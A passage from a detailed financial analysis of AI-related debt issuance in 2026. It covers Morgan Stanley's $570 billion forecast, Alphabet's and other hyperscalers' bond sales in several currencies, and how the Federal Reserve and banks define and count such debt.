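A 10% rise in capex almost triples the simple difference between capex and operating cash flow, and raises the full gap by about 18%. Because capex and cash flow are both large and nearly equal, a small percentage error in either causes a much larger percentage error in the difference between them. When capex rises but cash flow does not, outside money or savings must cover every extra dollar.

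In July, Alphabet raised its capex plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026). The midpoint rose by 8%.

Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter from a year earlier, while operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion. Much of the money was tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and other short-term items, which absorbed more than $17 billion after adding almost $4 billion a year earlier. Capex for the quarter was $51.4 billion.

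If Alphabet generates as much cash in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, and meets its capex plan, capex for the year will exceed operating cash flow by $26 billion to $36 billion. In June the same calculation gave $11 billion. Capex and operating cash flow are both large, so fairly ordinary changes in them roughly tripled the gap within five months.

### Selling shares instead of bonds

In early June, Alphabet sold $20.5 billion of common shares to the public and $10 billion to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, and raised another $19 billion from preferred shares that will later convert into common ones. It also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually on the stock market. The parts in the filing add up to almost $90 billion, more than the $85 billion usually reported, presumably because the final offering was larger than the one first announced.

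The nearly $50 billion that Alphabet received in June equals about 9% of Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast. If Alphabet had raised that money with bonds, the year's total would have been that much higher.

The other $40 billion affects debt less directly. Alphabet said it would use the money mainly to pay taxes on employee share awards, which made up a large part of the $12 billion in the table above. Paying these taxes with money from new shares leaves more operating cash flow for data centres.

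Alphabet has also stopped buying back shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Cancelling a buyback reduces the financing gap by as much as selling the same value of shares. Morgan Stanley's 2025 calculation assumed that hyperscalers would return about $550 billion to shareholders over four years, so this could free a lot of cash if other companies do the same.

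Share sales do not always reduce borrowing dollar for dollar, because a company with more equity can usually take on more debt before its credit rating suffers. Alphabet described its plan as a balance of operating cash flow, debt and equity. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, and the share sale may have made some of the later borrowing easier.

The June offering closed a few days before Reuters reported Morgan Stanley's forecast, so the bank may already have allowed for it. A similar sale by another hyperscaler later in the year would have been harder to anticipate.

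### Borrowing in 2026 for spending in 2027

Companies order equipment long before they pay for it. At the end of June, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. It also had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, $201 billion of them short-term. These obligations had reached $1.08 trillion by the end of September, with some payments due after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Not all of this is capex, since the June figure also included energy contracts and content licences.

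A company that knows it will owe this money can raise some of it early to avoid having to sell bonds when the market is weak and to spread a very large amount of borrowing over several deals. But it then pays interest on money it is not yet using.

Morgan Stanley's expectation of heavier issuance in late 2026 depended on its forecast for 2027. In August, Tirupattur said the bank's analysts expected capex at the four largest hyperscalers to rise 57% in 2027. They were still lowering their 2027 estimates of free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex. He concluded that the financing gap would widen.

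Growth of 57% from $700 billion in 2026 would bring the four companies' spending to about $1.1 trillion in 2027. As an illustration, suppose their operating cash flow was also $700 billion in 2026 and grew 20% to $840 billion in 2027. The gap between spending and cash flow would grow from zero to about $260 billion, before any dividends or acquisitions. If the companies borrowed a fifth of that in advance, 2026 issuance would rise by about $52 billion.

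This part of a calendar-year forecast is especially uncertain, because a hyperscaler with plenty of cash can just as easily wait until January.

### What could slow the spending

So far, companies and analysts have mostly revised capex upwards. Commitments as large as Alphabet's also make sudden cuts difficult. If spending falls behind plan, a shortage of places to put the chips is a more likely reason than deliberate cuts.

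In June, Tirupattur listed grid access, power-generation equipment, skilled labour and permits as serious constraints. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* projects that US data centres could need 74 gigawatts by 2028 and would lack access to about 49 gigawatts, or two-thirds, of that. If the projection is close to right, many planned data centres will open late unless developers find other sources of electricity.

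Local politics adds to the problem. Fortune's August article says that Morgan Stanley was more worried about local decisions adding up than about a nationwide federal ban on new data centres, which it did not expect. Washington has little power to overrule those local decisions.

The effect of a delay on debt issuance depends on whether the developer has already sold its bonds. A developer that cannot get a permit will probably put off the sale, because investors have no project to lend against. If construction falls behind after the sale, the full amount still counts towards that year's issuance, and the developer may need to borrow more to cover the extra cost.

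Hyperscalers have more freedom because, if a building is late, they can delay buying its chips and sell fewer bonds, or borrow as planned and hold the cash. By June 2026, though, companies had already ordered much of the equipment they would pay for that year. Power and permit problems were therefore a bigger threat to the $1.2 trillion forecast for 2027, and to any part of it they planned to finance early.

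## Issuance from January to May 2026 and the pace it implied

By Morgan Stanley's count, companies sold nearly $236 billion of AI-linked debt from January to May 2026, or about $47 billion a month. To reach $570 billion, they had to sell another $334 billion from June to December, or about $48 billion a month, which is almost the same rate. At the January to May rate, the full-year total would be $566 billion if calculated by month, or almost exactly $570 billion if calculated by day.

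The forecast is therefore close to what a simple extrapolation would give. Ajmera reported that the bank expected issuance to "ramp in second half of 2026", but a total of $570 billion leaves little room for that. For sales in July to December to be 20% higher than in January to June, first-half sales would have to total about $259 billion. That would leave only $23 billion for June, about half the monthly average for January to May.

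The bank's forecasts for particular kinds of debt suggest that its total reflected its view of the second half and was not just an extrapolation. Campbell and Patkar put high-yield issuance at about $40 billion by mid-June and expected only $20 billion more by December, so they thought that market would slow sharply. Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in February and did not expect to sell more debt in 2026, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). The table below leaves out high-yield debt and then Oracle's bonds.

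| | January–May, $ billion a month | June–December, $ billion a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-linked debt | 47.2 | 47.7 | +1% |
| Without high yield | 39.2 | 44.9 | +14% |
| Without high yield or Oracle's bonds | 34.2 | 44.9 | +31% |

The remaining borrowers, mainly the other hyperscalers and the chipmakers, would have to borrow nearly a third faster than before, even though the overall rate barely changes. These figures are rough because the $40 billion of high-yield debt includes sales through mid-June and may include some from late 2025.

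Bond sales usually slow in August and late December. If August and December each had half the issuance of a normal month, the other five months after May would need to average about $56 billion to reach the forecast.

The bank may also have forecast cautiously, thinking issuance more likely to exceed $570 billion than to fall short, but it has not said so publicly.

### Why growth was bound to slow

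The January to May total was about four times as large as a year earlier, which implies issuance of about $59 billion in the same months of 2025. Because "fourfold" is rounded, the true amount could be between about $52 billion and $67 billion. Issuance for all of 2025 was less than $285 billion.

If the 2025 total was close to that ceiling, companies sold about $226 billion of it, or nearly four-fifths, after May. If the total was lower, issuance had to grow faster over the remaining seven months of 2026 to meet the forecast.

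| Total for 2025, $ billion | Sold June–December 2025, $ billion | Growth needed in June–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 285 | 226 | 48% |
| 260 | 201 | 66% |
| 235 | 176 | 90% |

The bottom row uses $235 billion, the total that would make the June forecast consistent with the growth rate in the bank's December 2025 forecast. On any of these totals, growth had to fall far below the 300% of the first five months. That could happen without any slowdown in borrowing, because issuance had been higher in the later months of 2025, against which the rest of 2026 would be compared.

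*An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) reports that hyperscalers issued $109 billion of bonds in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months. Adding the $27 billion of bonds for Meta's Hyperion data centre campus brings the total for those four months to about $117 billion, or about $29 billion a month. AI-linked debt of all kinds had averaged $12 billion a month from January to May 2025.

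So the "fourfold" figure in the news reports reflects the quiet spring of 2025 more than where 2026 was heading. The monthly amounts are a better guide to the pace of issuance in 2026, although they also have problems.

### $570 billion or $500 billion

Patkar's podcast figures of 18 June were close to $250 billion so far and about $500 billion for the year, a total much easier to reach than $570 billion. Issuance stood at $236 billion at the end of May, so reaching $500 billion would require about $38 billion a month for the rest of the year, roughly a fifth less than the average from January to May.

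The main reason to treat the $500 billion as a rounded figure rather than a separate forecast is that a slowdown would be hard to reconcile with what the bank had told clients about the second half.

Patkar might also have been leaving out some kinds of debt that the research note included, but a narrower definition should lower both of Patkar's numbers, and only the full-year one is lower. If the podcast definition covered 88% of the debt in the note (the ratio of $500 billion to $570 billion), issuance would have been about $207 billion at the end of May, and companies would have needed to sell another $43 billion in 18 days to reach $250 billion. Single deals are large enough to make that possible, but according to AI Brief, the bank was already using the $250 billion figure by 4 June.

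The same objection applies more strongly to the idea that the $570 billion figure is global and the $500 billion figure covers only dollar debt. Hyperscalers had sold more than $50 billion of debt in other currencies, so the dollar total was at most $186 billion at the end of May and could hardly have reached $250 billion by mid-June. Patkar also mentioned the sales in other currencies in the same conversation.

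The bank could have cut its forecast between the note and the podcast, but a $70 billion cut in about a week would be odd without an explanation. Rounding still seems the most likely reason for the difference, though Morgan Stanley has not confirmed any of these possibilities.

### The main bond sales from February to May

Hyperscaler bonds made up about two-thirds of the $236 billion. The table lists the large sales, with amounts in other currencies converted at roughly the exchange rates of the time.

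| Date (2026) | Borrower | Amount | $ billion | Maturities | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Oracle | $25bn | 25.0 | 3 to 40 years | $129bn at peak |
| 9 February | Alphabet | $20bn | 20.0 | 2029 to 2066 | $103bn at peak |
| 10 February | Alphabet | £5.5bn | 7.5 | 2029 to 2126 | Almost £10bn for the 100-year part |
| 10 February | Alphabet | CHF 3.055bn | 4.0 | 2029 to 2051 | – |
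| 10 March | Amazon | $37bn | 37.0 | 2 to 50 years | $126bn at peak |
| 11 March | Amazon | €14.5bn | 16.8 | 2028 to 2064 | – |
| 30 April | Meta | $25bn | 25.0 | – | $96bn at peak |
| About 6 May | Alphabet | €9bn | 10.6 | 2030 to 2063 | More than €18.3bn |
| About 6 May | Alphabet | C$8.5bn | 6.2 | 2031 to 2056 | More than C$20bn |
| 12 May | Amazon | CHF 2.82bn | 3.6 | 3 to 25 years | – |
| 15 May | Alphabet | ¥576.5bn | 3.6 | 2029 to 2066 | – |
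| Total | | | 159.3 | | |

About $107 billion of this was in dollars and $52 billion in other currencies. Patkar's "north of" $100 billion and $50 billion were therefore close to these amounts, unless the table omits some smaller sales. The hyperscaler bonds above Patkar's round figures account for only about $9 billion of the $46 billion that the bank's named categories left unexplained. PIMCO's $136 billion of hyperscaler debt is well above the dollar total, so it probably includes some bonds in other currencies.

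**Oracle.** The $25 billion bond sale came a day after Oracle said it would raise about the same amount by selling equity. That announcement reassured some bond investors, who had expected Oracle to borrow $40 billion to $60 billion in 2026. Eufinger and Sakasai give the size of the bond sale as $30 billion, but Oracle (2026) said that total included preferred stock. The $5 billion of preferred stock is equity, so it does not belong in a count of bonds.

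Oracle's promise to sell no more bonds does not bind the developers who build data centres for it. Banks had already arranged $38 billion of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle intends to rent. Developers could continue to borrow this way all year without the debt appearing under Oracle's name.

In February, Alphabet expected to raise $15 billion from dollar bonds but raised $20 billion, in seven parts that the law firm Cleary Gottlieb lists in *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). The next day it sold bonds in sterling and Swiss francs, which brought the total to almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours.

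The sterling sale included £1 billion of bonds that Alphabet does not have to repay until 2126. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026), no technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997. British pension funds and insurers wanted the bonds because they must make payments many decades from now. Alex Ralph, a bond fund manager at Nedgroup Investments, was less keen and said that 100-year bonds tend to appear near the top of a market.

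Alphabet's 100-year bond pays 6.125% a year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Discounted at that rate, the £1 billion due in 2126 is worth only about £2.6 million today, so buyers are paying almost entirely for the interest. But £1 billion of 100-year bonds adds the same amount to total issuance as £1 billion of three-year bonds, even though the company would have to refinance the three-year debt 33 times to borrow for as long.

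In March, Amazon raised $53.8 billion in two days, the largest corporate bond sale ever, as IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) reports. The previous record was Verizon's $49 billion sale in 2013. War in the Middle East had shut the US market for new bonds the day before Amazon began its sale.

Amazon first planned to raise $25 billion to $30 billion in dollars, according to Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly $50 billion in bonds* (2026), and increased the sale to $37 billion as orders came in. A filing by Amazon (2026) lists the eight sets of euro notes. Some of the money was for an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which most people would call AI spending even though it does not buy Amazon a data centre.

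In April, Meta sold $25 billion of debt in six parts, an amount Reuters (2026) took from a regulatory filing. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reports that orders peaked at $96 billion, compared with about $125 billion for Meta's $30 billion sale in October.

Most of the order figures in the table are peaks. Investors often cut or withdraw their orders when the banks running a sale lower the yield on offer, so the final figures are smaller. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) puts the final orders at $119 billion for Amazon's dollar bonds and $109 billion for Oracle's. Amazon's order book was the largest ever by that measure.

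### Borrowing outside the dollar

In May, almost all the new hyperscaler bonds in the table were in other currencies. Alphabet's first sales that month were in euros and Canadian dollars. The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026) describes the Canadian-dollar sale as the largest ever by an investment-grade company in that currency.

Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the total for its Canadian-dollar offering as C$9.5 billion, but the four parts it lists add up to C$8.5 billion. The lower figure is right and matches the press reports and Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026).

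Amazon followed with its first Swiss franc bonds, sold in six parts. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026) valued them at $3.6 billion, and Schellenberg Wittmer (2026), the Swiss law firm that advised the banks, confirms the amount of CHF 2.82 billion. The Bloomberg article also describes Alphabet's February bonds as "dollar and euro notes", but they were in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs.

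Three days later Alphabet sold its first yen bonds, raising ¥576.5 billion. That beat the previous record for a foreign company, the ¥430 billion that Berkshire Hathaway raised in 2019, according to Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion, largest such issue by foreign company* (2026). About 80% of the yen debt is due by 2033, based on the list in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural ¥576.5 Billion Offering* (2026), whereas the sterling buyers had been willing to lend for much longer.

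Bloomberg reported at the time that the yen sale would bring Alphabet's borrowing for the year to nearly $60 billion. The sales in the table total only about $52 billion, and Bloomberg gave no breakdown that would explain the difference.

The hyperscalers went abroad mainly to avoid selling too many bonds in one place. Technology companies had accounted for nearly 40% of non-financial high-grade US corporate bond sales in 2026, according to a Barclays analysis that Swissinfo cites. Teddy Hodgson, who co-heads investment-grade debt sales at Morgan Stanley, did not think any of the hyperscalers had exhausted the US market. But he argued that a company that relied only on dollars might saturate that market, and by then its rivals would already have regular buyers elsewhere. Morgan Stanley had an interest in making this case because it was helping to run the yen sale.

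Lower interest rates are a weaker reason to borrow in foreign currencies than they seem. On bonds due in 2036, Alphabet pays 4.8% in dollars, 4.35% in Canadian dollars, 3.19% in yen and 1.25% in Swiss francs, but these rates mostly reflect the general level of interest rates in each country. If Alphabet converts the francs to dollars and locks in the exchange rate for buying them back, the cost of that contract cancels most of the saving. Without the contract, it risks a rise in the franc that would make the debt more expensive to repay.

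Borrowing outside the dollar was also concentrated in a few companies, even though it spanned several currencies. Alphabet raised about 60% of its money that way and Amazon about 35%, while Oracle and Meta sold only dollar bonds. If Meta or Microsoft had borrowed as Alphabet did, sales in other currencies could have grown a lot in the second half.

AI companies can borrow only so much in smaller currency markets. Alphabet's sterling sale was nearly twice as large as the previous corporate record in that currency. Fukase reports in *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer* that foreign companies had sold about ¥1.6 trillion of yen bonds by mid-May, more than a third of it Alphabet's. Yet Alphabet's yen sale raised only $3.6 billion, about as much as AI borrowers needed to raise every two or three days to meet the forecast. Some analysts and investors also worried that the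 hyperscalers would crowd out local companies, which have fewer places to borrow.

### Why the monthly average is a poor guide

Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised $135 billion on six days across February, March and April. That is 57% of all the AI-linked debt sold by the end of May.

A rate based on so few sales depends heavily on the date it is calculated. Each rate in the next table is the running total for the bonds listed above, divided by the number of days since 1 January and multiplied by 365.

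| Date of calculation | Hyperscaler bonds sold so far, $ billion | Implied total for 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 56.5 | 303 |
| 11 March | 110.3 | 575 |
| 29 April | 110.3 | 338 |
| 30 April | 135.3 | 412 |
| 31 May | 159.3 | 385 |

Amazon's sale nearly doubled the implied annual total in two days, but most of that increase disappeared over the seven quiet weeks that followed. Bankers also found the pace hard to judge at the time. John Servidea, who co-heads investment-grade debt sales at JPMorgan, told IFR in March that hyperscaler issuance had arguably been running below expectations until Amazon's sale put it back on track.

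The total for all AI-linked debt is steadier because it includes many smaller deals, but the timing of one company's borrowing can still distort the extrapolation. If Amazon had waited until June to borrow, actual sales for 2026 would have been the same, but the January to May total would have been $182 billion, and extrapolating it would have given $437 billion for the year instead of $566 billion.

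The close match between the January to May rate and the forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was right. The final result also depends on timing, since postponing one sale as large as Amazon's from December to January would lower the 2026 total by about 9%.

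## Other counts of AI debt and why they differ

Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast uses its own definition of AI-linked debt, and other institutions define it differently. Their totals for 2025 and 2026 range from $121 billion to $1.2 trillion. The Federal Reserve found more than $680 billion by October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. In late November, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave that figure from an unnamed author.

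The table compares the main counts, with Morgan Stanley's forecast in the last row. A dash means that the detail is unclear.

| Who counted | Borrowers | Instruments | Currencies | Period | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | – | 2025, to mid-November | 121 |
| Bank of America | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | Several | 2026, to early June | 159 |
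| Bank of America, March forecast | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | – | All of 2026 | 175 |
| UBS | Technology companies | Loans and bonds | – | 2025, to November | About 700 |
| JPMorgan | Companies tied to AI | Bonds | – | Outstanding in autumn 2025 | 1,200 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related borrowers | – | – | 2026, to early August | Nearly 500 |
| Federal Reserve | Borrowers tied to advanced computing | Public deals and Rule 144A sales | – | 2026, to October (probably) | More than 680 |
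| Unknown, from EconoTimes | – | – | – | 2026 | 599 |
| Morgan Stanley, June forecast | Companies worldwide | Bonds, securitised debt and some loans | Several | All of 2026 | Nearly 570 |

### Companies, sectors and stocks of debt

Bank of America's count is the easiest to check because it covers only the bonds of five well-known companies. Its figure of $159 billion for 2026 matches the main hyperscaler bond sales through the end of May, which total $159.3 billion. Only $107 billion of those sales were in dollars, so the bank almost certainly counts other currencies too.

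In March the bank raised its forecast for the year to $175 billion. By early June the companies had sold debt equal to 91% of that amount. EconoTimes cites a much higher 2026 estimate for the same five companies, between $228 billion and $296 billion, again without saying who made it.

Counting the debt issued by five companies requires no judgement about what each bond pays for, but it leaves out every developer, crypto miner and neocloud, and includes the money Alphabet borrowed and spent on acquisitions.

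UBS counted the whole technology sector and found about $700 billion of loans and bonds in 2025, with more than a month of the year left. Morgan Stanley's total for all of 2025 was below $285 billion. The UBS figure presumably includes a lot of borrowing that has little to do with data centres, such as software companies refinancing old loans.

UBS's figure for AI borrowing in 2025, $700 billion, was higher than Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast for 2026, even though Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to more than double that year. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that borrowing was about to fall by a fifth. If Morgan Stanley's own 2025 total was $235 billion, its 2026 forecast was 2.4 times as large, and UBS's 2025 figure was three times as large. The choice of definition therefore affected the total more than a year of very fast growth did. A different 2025 total would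 change both multiples, but UBS's would still be higher.

JPMorgan's $1.2 trillion figure is debt outstanding in autumn 2025, not a year's issuance. It also includes utilities' debt, and if JPMorgan counted all of a utility's bonds, some would date from long before the AI boom.

### The Federal Reserve's measure

The Fed published its figure on 13 November 2026 in its *Financial Stability Report*, a regular review of threats to the financial system. Lichtenberg notes that this edition had a section on borrowing for data centres, which none of the previous five had.

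The Fed measures debt tied to "advanced computing". Issuance rose from $130 billion in all of 2023 to more than $680 billion by October 2026. Over the same period, advanced computing's share of investment-grade debt sold by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% to about 31%. A Chinese-language summary of the report, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), adds that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt and that the mix had widened from corporate bonds to structured credit and project finance.

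According to EconoTimes, the Fed counts public deals and private sales under Rule 144A, but leaves out placements under Section 4(a)(2). Under US securities law, a company normally has to register bonds with the securities regulator before selling them to the general public. Rule 144A lets banks resell unregistered bonds to large institutions, which can then trade them with each other. In a traditional Section 4(a)(2) placement, the borrower deals directly with a small group of investors, often insurers, who tend to keep the debt.

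The excluded placements could be large. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply $200 billion a year for data centres, or about $167 billion over ten months. If none of that went through Rule 144A, it would raise the Fed's total to almost $850 billion. Some of it surely did, so the real addition would be smaller. The Fed says private credit deals make the full amount of debt harder to measure.

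Goldman Sachs may be using a similar definition to the Fed's. Its total of nearly $500 billion by early August averages about $69 billion a month, the same as the Fed's total up to late October. Morgan Stanley's count averaged only $47 billion a month from January to May. Faster borrowing over the summer could explain some of the difference, but the averages don't show how much is due to that and how much to a broader definition. We therefore can't tell from the Fed's total alone whether Morgan Stanley's forecast came true.

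### Whether the $680 billion covers 2026 alone

Lichtenberg, EconoTimes and 樊 all give $680 billion as the total reached "by October", but none gives a starting date. The most plausible one is 1 January 2026, because the Fed compares the figure with "all of 2023", an odd phrase unless the newer figure covers only part of a year. The Fed's percentages for investment-grade debt also compare 2023 with 2026.

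A running total since the start of 2023 would not fit the other counts. Subtracting the $130 billion for 2023 would leave $550 billion for everything since. Goldman Sachs found nearly $500 billion in the first seven months of 2026, so only about $50 billion would remain for 2024, 2025 and the autumn of 2026. The five hyperscalers sold more than twice that remainder in 2025.

The 12 months up to October 2026 are harder to rule out. That period would include November and December 2025. Hyperscaler bonds and the Hyperion deal together averaged about $29 billion a month in late 2025. Subtracting two months at that rate would reduce the 2026 part of the Fed's total to about $620 billion.

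The Fed also estimates that borrowers had more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing outstanding in October. That total is harder to reconcile with sales of $680 billion in 2026. Together with sales of $130 billion in 2023, they would account for $810 billion of it, leaving about $290 billion for 2024, 2025 and all the years before 2023. Morgan Stanley's total for 2025 alone may have been about $235 billion. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because borrowers have repaid some older debt and the word "public" may mean that the $1.1 trillion excludes Rule 144A bonds. The $680 billion still very probably covers January to October 2026, but the Fed's starting date is an inference.

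The $1.1 trillion also shows that JPMorgan's definition is much broader, because JPMorgan had already counted $1.2 trillion about a year earlier, before companies sold hundreds of billions of dollars of new debt.

### The $599 billion estimate

EconoTimes credits the $599 billion only to "a market estimate". The figure's origin and definition are unknown, so it could be a count of sales up to late November or a forecast for the full year.

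The number is only 5% above Morgan Stanley's forecast, but nothing in the article links it to the bank or suggests that it is an update. It is also too poorly documented to test the forecast against.

The same article puts investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion and broader measures that include high yield at $570 billion to $680 billion. The ends of that range match Morgan Stanley's forecast from June and the Fed's count from October. EconoTimes therefore seems to have combined a full-year forecast and a ten-month count into one range. It does warn readers not to treat the $599 billion as part of the Fed's larger total.

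### How each count would treat the Hyperion bonds

The $27.3 billion of bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus are a useful test case because the borrower was Beignet Investor, not Meta. The next table shows whether each count's definition would cover such a bond, regardless of the count's dates.

| Count | Would it include the bonds? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | No | Beignet is not one of the five hyperscalers |
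| Morgan Stanley | Probably | Patkar listed "private style data center deals" |
| Federal Reserve | Probably | Investors trade the bonds, which suggests a Rule 144A sale |
| Goldman Sachs | Probably | The bonds pay for an AI data centre |
| UBS | Unclear | Beignet finances a property, so UBS may not class it as a technology company |
| JPMorgan | Unclear | JPMorgan may not have tied a special-purpose company to AI |

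The Hyperion bonds date from 2025, but the same question arises for 2026 with the $14 billion of notes for Oracle's Michigan campus. Whether the Fed counted those notes depends on how the borrower sold them.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that capital spending at the five hyperscalers will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The companies are responding by using more leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles.

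The choice of financing structure can change a count of AI debt even when the data centre stays the same. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, with about $27 billion going to computing equipment and $14 billion to property and power infrastructure. In the illustration below, a hyperscaler always uses the campus, and any developer borrows the full cost of its part.

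| Who pays for the campus | New debt, $ billion | Bank of America's method | The Fed's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hyperscaler sells bonds for everything | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| The hyperscaler sells bonds for the equipment, and a developer sells Rule 144A bonds for the rest | 41 | 27 | 41 |
| The hyperscaler sells bonds for the equipment, and a developer borrows directly from insurers | 41 | 27 | 27 |
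| The hyperscaler buys the equipment with cash, and a developer sells Rule 144A bonds for the rest | 14 | 0 | 14 |

If hyperscalers moved from the first arrangement to the second, Bank of America's count would fall by a third with no change in the amount borrowed. A narrow count can therefore understate growth when companies shift towards leasing.

### Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees

In the Hyperion deal, Meta itself took on a lease and a guarantee, which don't belong in any of the counts above because they aren't debt issuance. The Fed measured obligations of this kind separately at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

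It found that the seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. It also found more than $2 trillion of other commitments, according to Lichtenberg. These were mostly contracts to buy goods such as chips and energy, including take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes money even if it doesn't want the goods. The rest were guarantees like Meta's. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

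Barr described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". It is a maximum because a guarantee costs nothing unless something goes wrong. It is nominal because the Fed added up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones. The Fed warns that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt.

A company that agrees to pay rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years has an undiscounted commitment of $20 billion. The same payments would repay a 20-year loan of about $12.5 billion at 5% interest. The lease adds $20 billion to the Fed's total, while the loan adds about $12.5 billion to a count of debt, because the debt figure leaves out future interest and the rent includes the landlord's financing costs.

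Adding the $3 trillion to a count of AI debt would also count some money twice. Meta's rent will repay the Hyperion bonds, so the bonds and the lease largely record the same payments.

In the financial newsletter *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings, using the reporting date closest to 30 June 2026.

| Type of commitment | Amount, $ billion | Large items, $ billion |
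|---|---|---|
| Leases yet to start | 1,140 | Microsoft 329 |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 | Alphabet 707, Nvidia 279 |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | 115 | Alphabet 51, Broadcom 29, Meta 28 |
| Total | About 3,180 | |

The newsletter puts the total in the Fed's chart at about $3.07 trillion, so the two totals are within 4% of each other. The Fed has not said exactly which contracts it counted, and classifying them takes some judgement. For example, Alphabet's filing lists $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June, about $100 billion more than the newsletter's figure for Alphabet's contracts.

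Most of the $3 trillion is therefore the companies' future rent and purchases. Much of it will become ordinary costs and capital spending, which they may pay from operating cash flow without borrowing. Some of it, such as Alphabet's content licences, has little to do with AI.

Guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of the total. This may be too high, because the newsletter chose to treat Alphabet's $43.8 billion of credit support for data-centre vehicles as a guarantee. Without that support, the share would be about 2.3%.

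But the share can change quickly. On 17 August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or failed to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin, and shrinks over 20 years. The agreement nearly doubles the guarantees in the table, to $220 billion, or about 7% of the enlarged total. It was made after the date of the Fed's chart, and the Fed has not said whether the chart includes it.

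Guarantees and leases also matter more than their size suggests, because they help weaker companies borrow against buildings and, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) notes, against chips. The resulting debt belongs in a broad count of AI issuance, but only the Fed's $3 trillion figure includes the guarantee or lease behind it.

The Fed's total doesn't cover the whole industry either. It excludes OpenAI's rent in Ohio, for example, because OpenAI is not one of the seven companies. Many AI deals are circular, meaning that a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review for the International Monetary Fund of 14 transactions since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt,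 in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

That $650 billion covers a few very large deals over several years, so its closeness to the Fed's $680 billion is a coincidence. The revenue commitments are also an unreliable guide to future income, because the customers may need more outside money to honour them. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge.

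The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. That is about $1 trillion more than the $3.07 trillion on the Fed's chart, but the British estimate includes debt, which the Fed reports separately. Barr expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion before the end of 2026, although EconoTimes says it had already done so by the middle of the year. Adding $800 billion to the Fed's figure gives almost $3.9 trillion, so the two central banks are probably describing much the same obligations, even though the Fed's group includes two chipmakers, Nvidia and Broadcom, and the Bank of England's estimate is for hyperscalers.

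## Issuance from June to early December 2026

By 29 November 2026, companies had sold $599 billion of AI-linked debt, about 5% more than Morgan Stanley had forecast for the whole year. The figure comes from 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, which describes it as a running total of debt already sold. It is presumably the same $599 billion that EconoTimes published a day earlier. But it is still unknown who compiled the figure, and Morgan Stanley's own total for the period isn't public, so the figure can't prove that the forecast came true.

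### The June surge

June was the busiest month of the year, with $115 billion of debt sales by the same count. To meet Morgan Stanley's forecast, companies needed to sell only about $48 billion a month from June to December.

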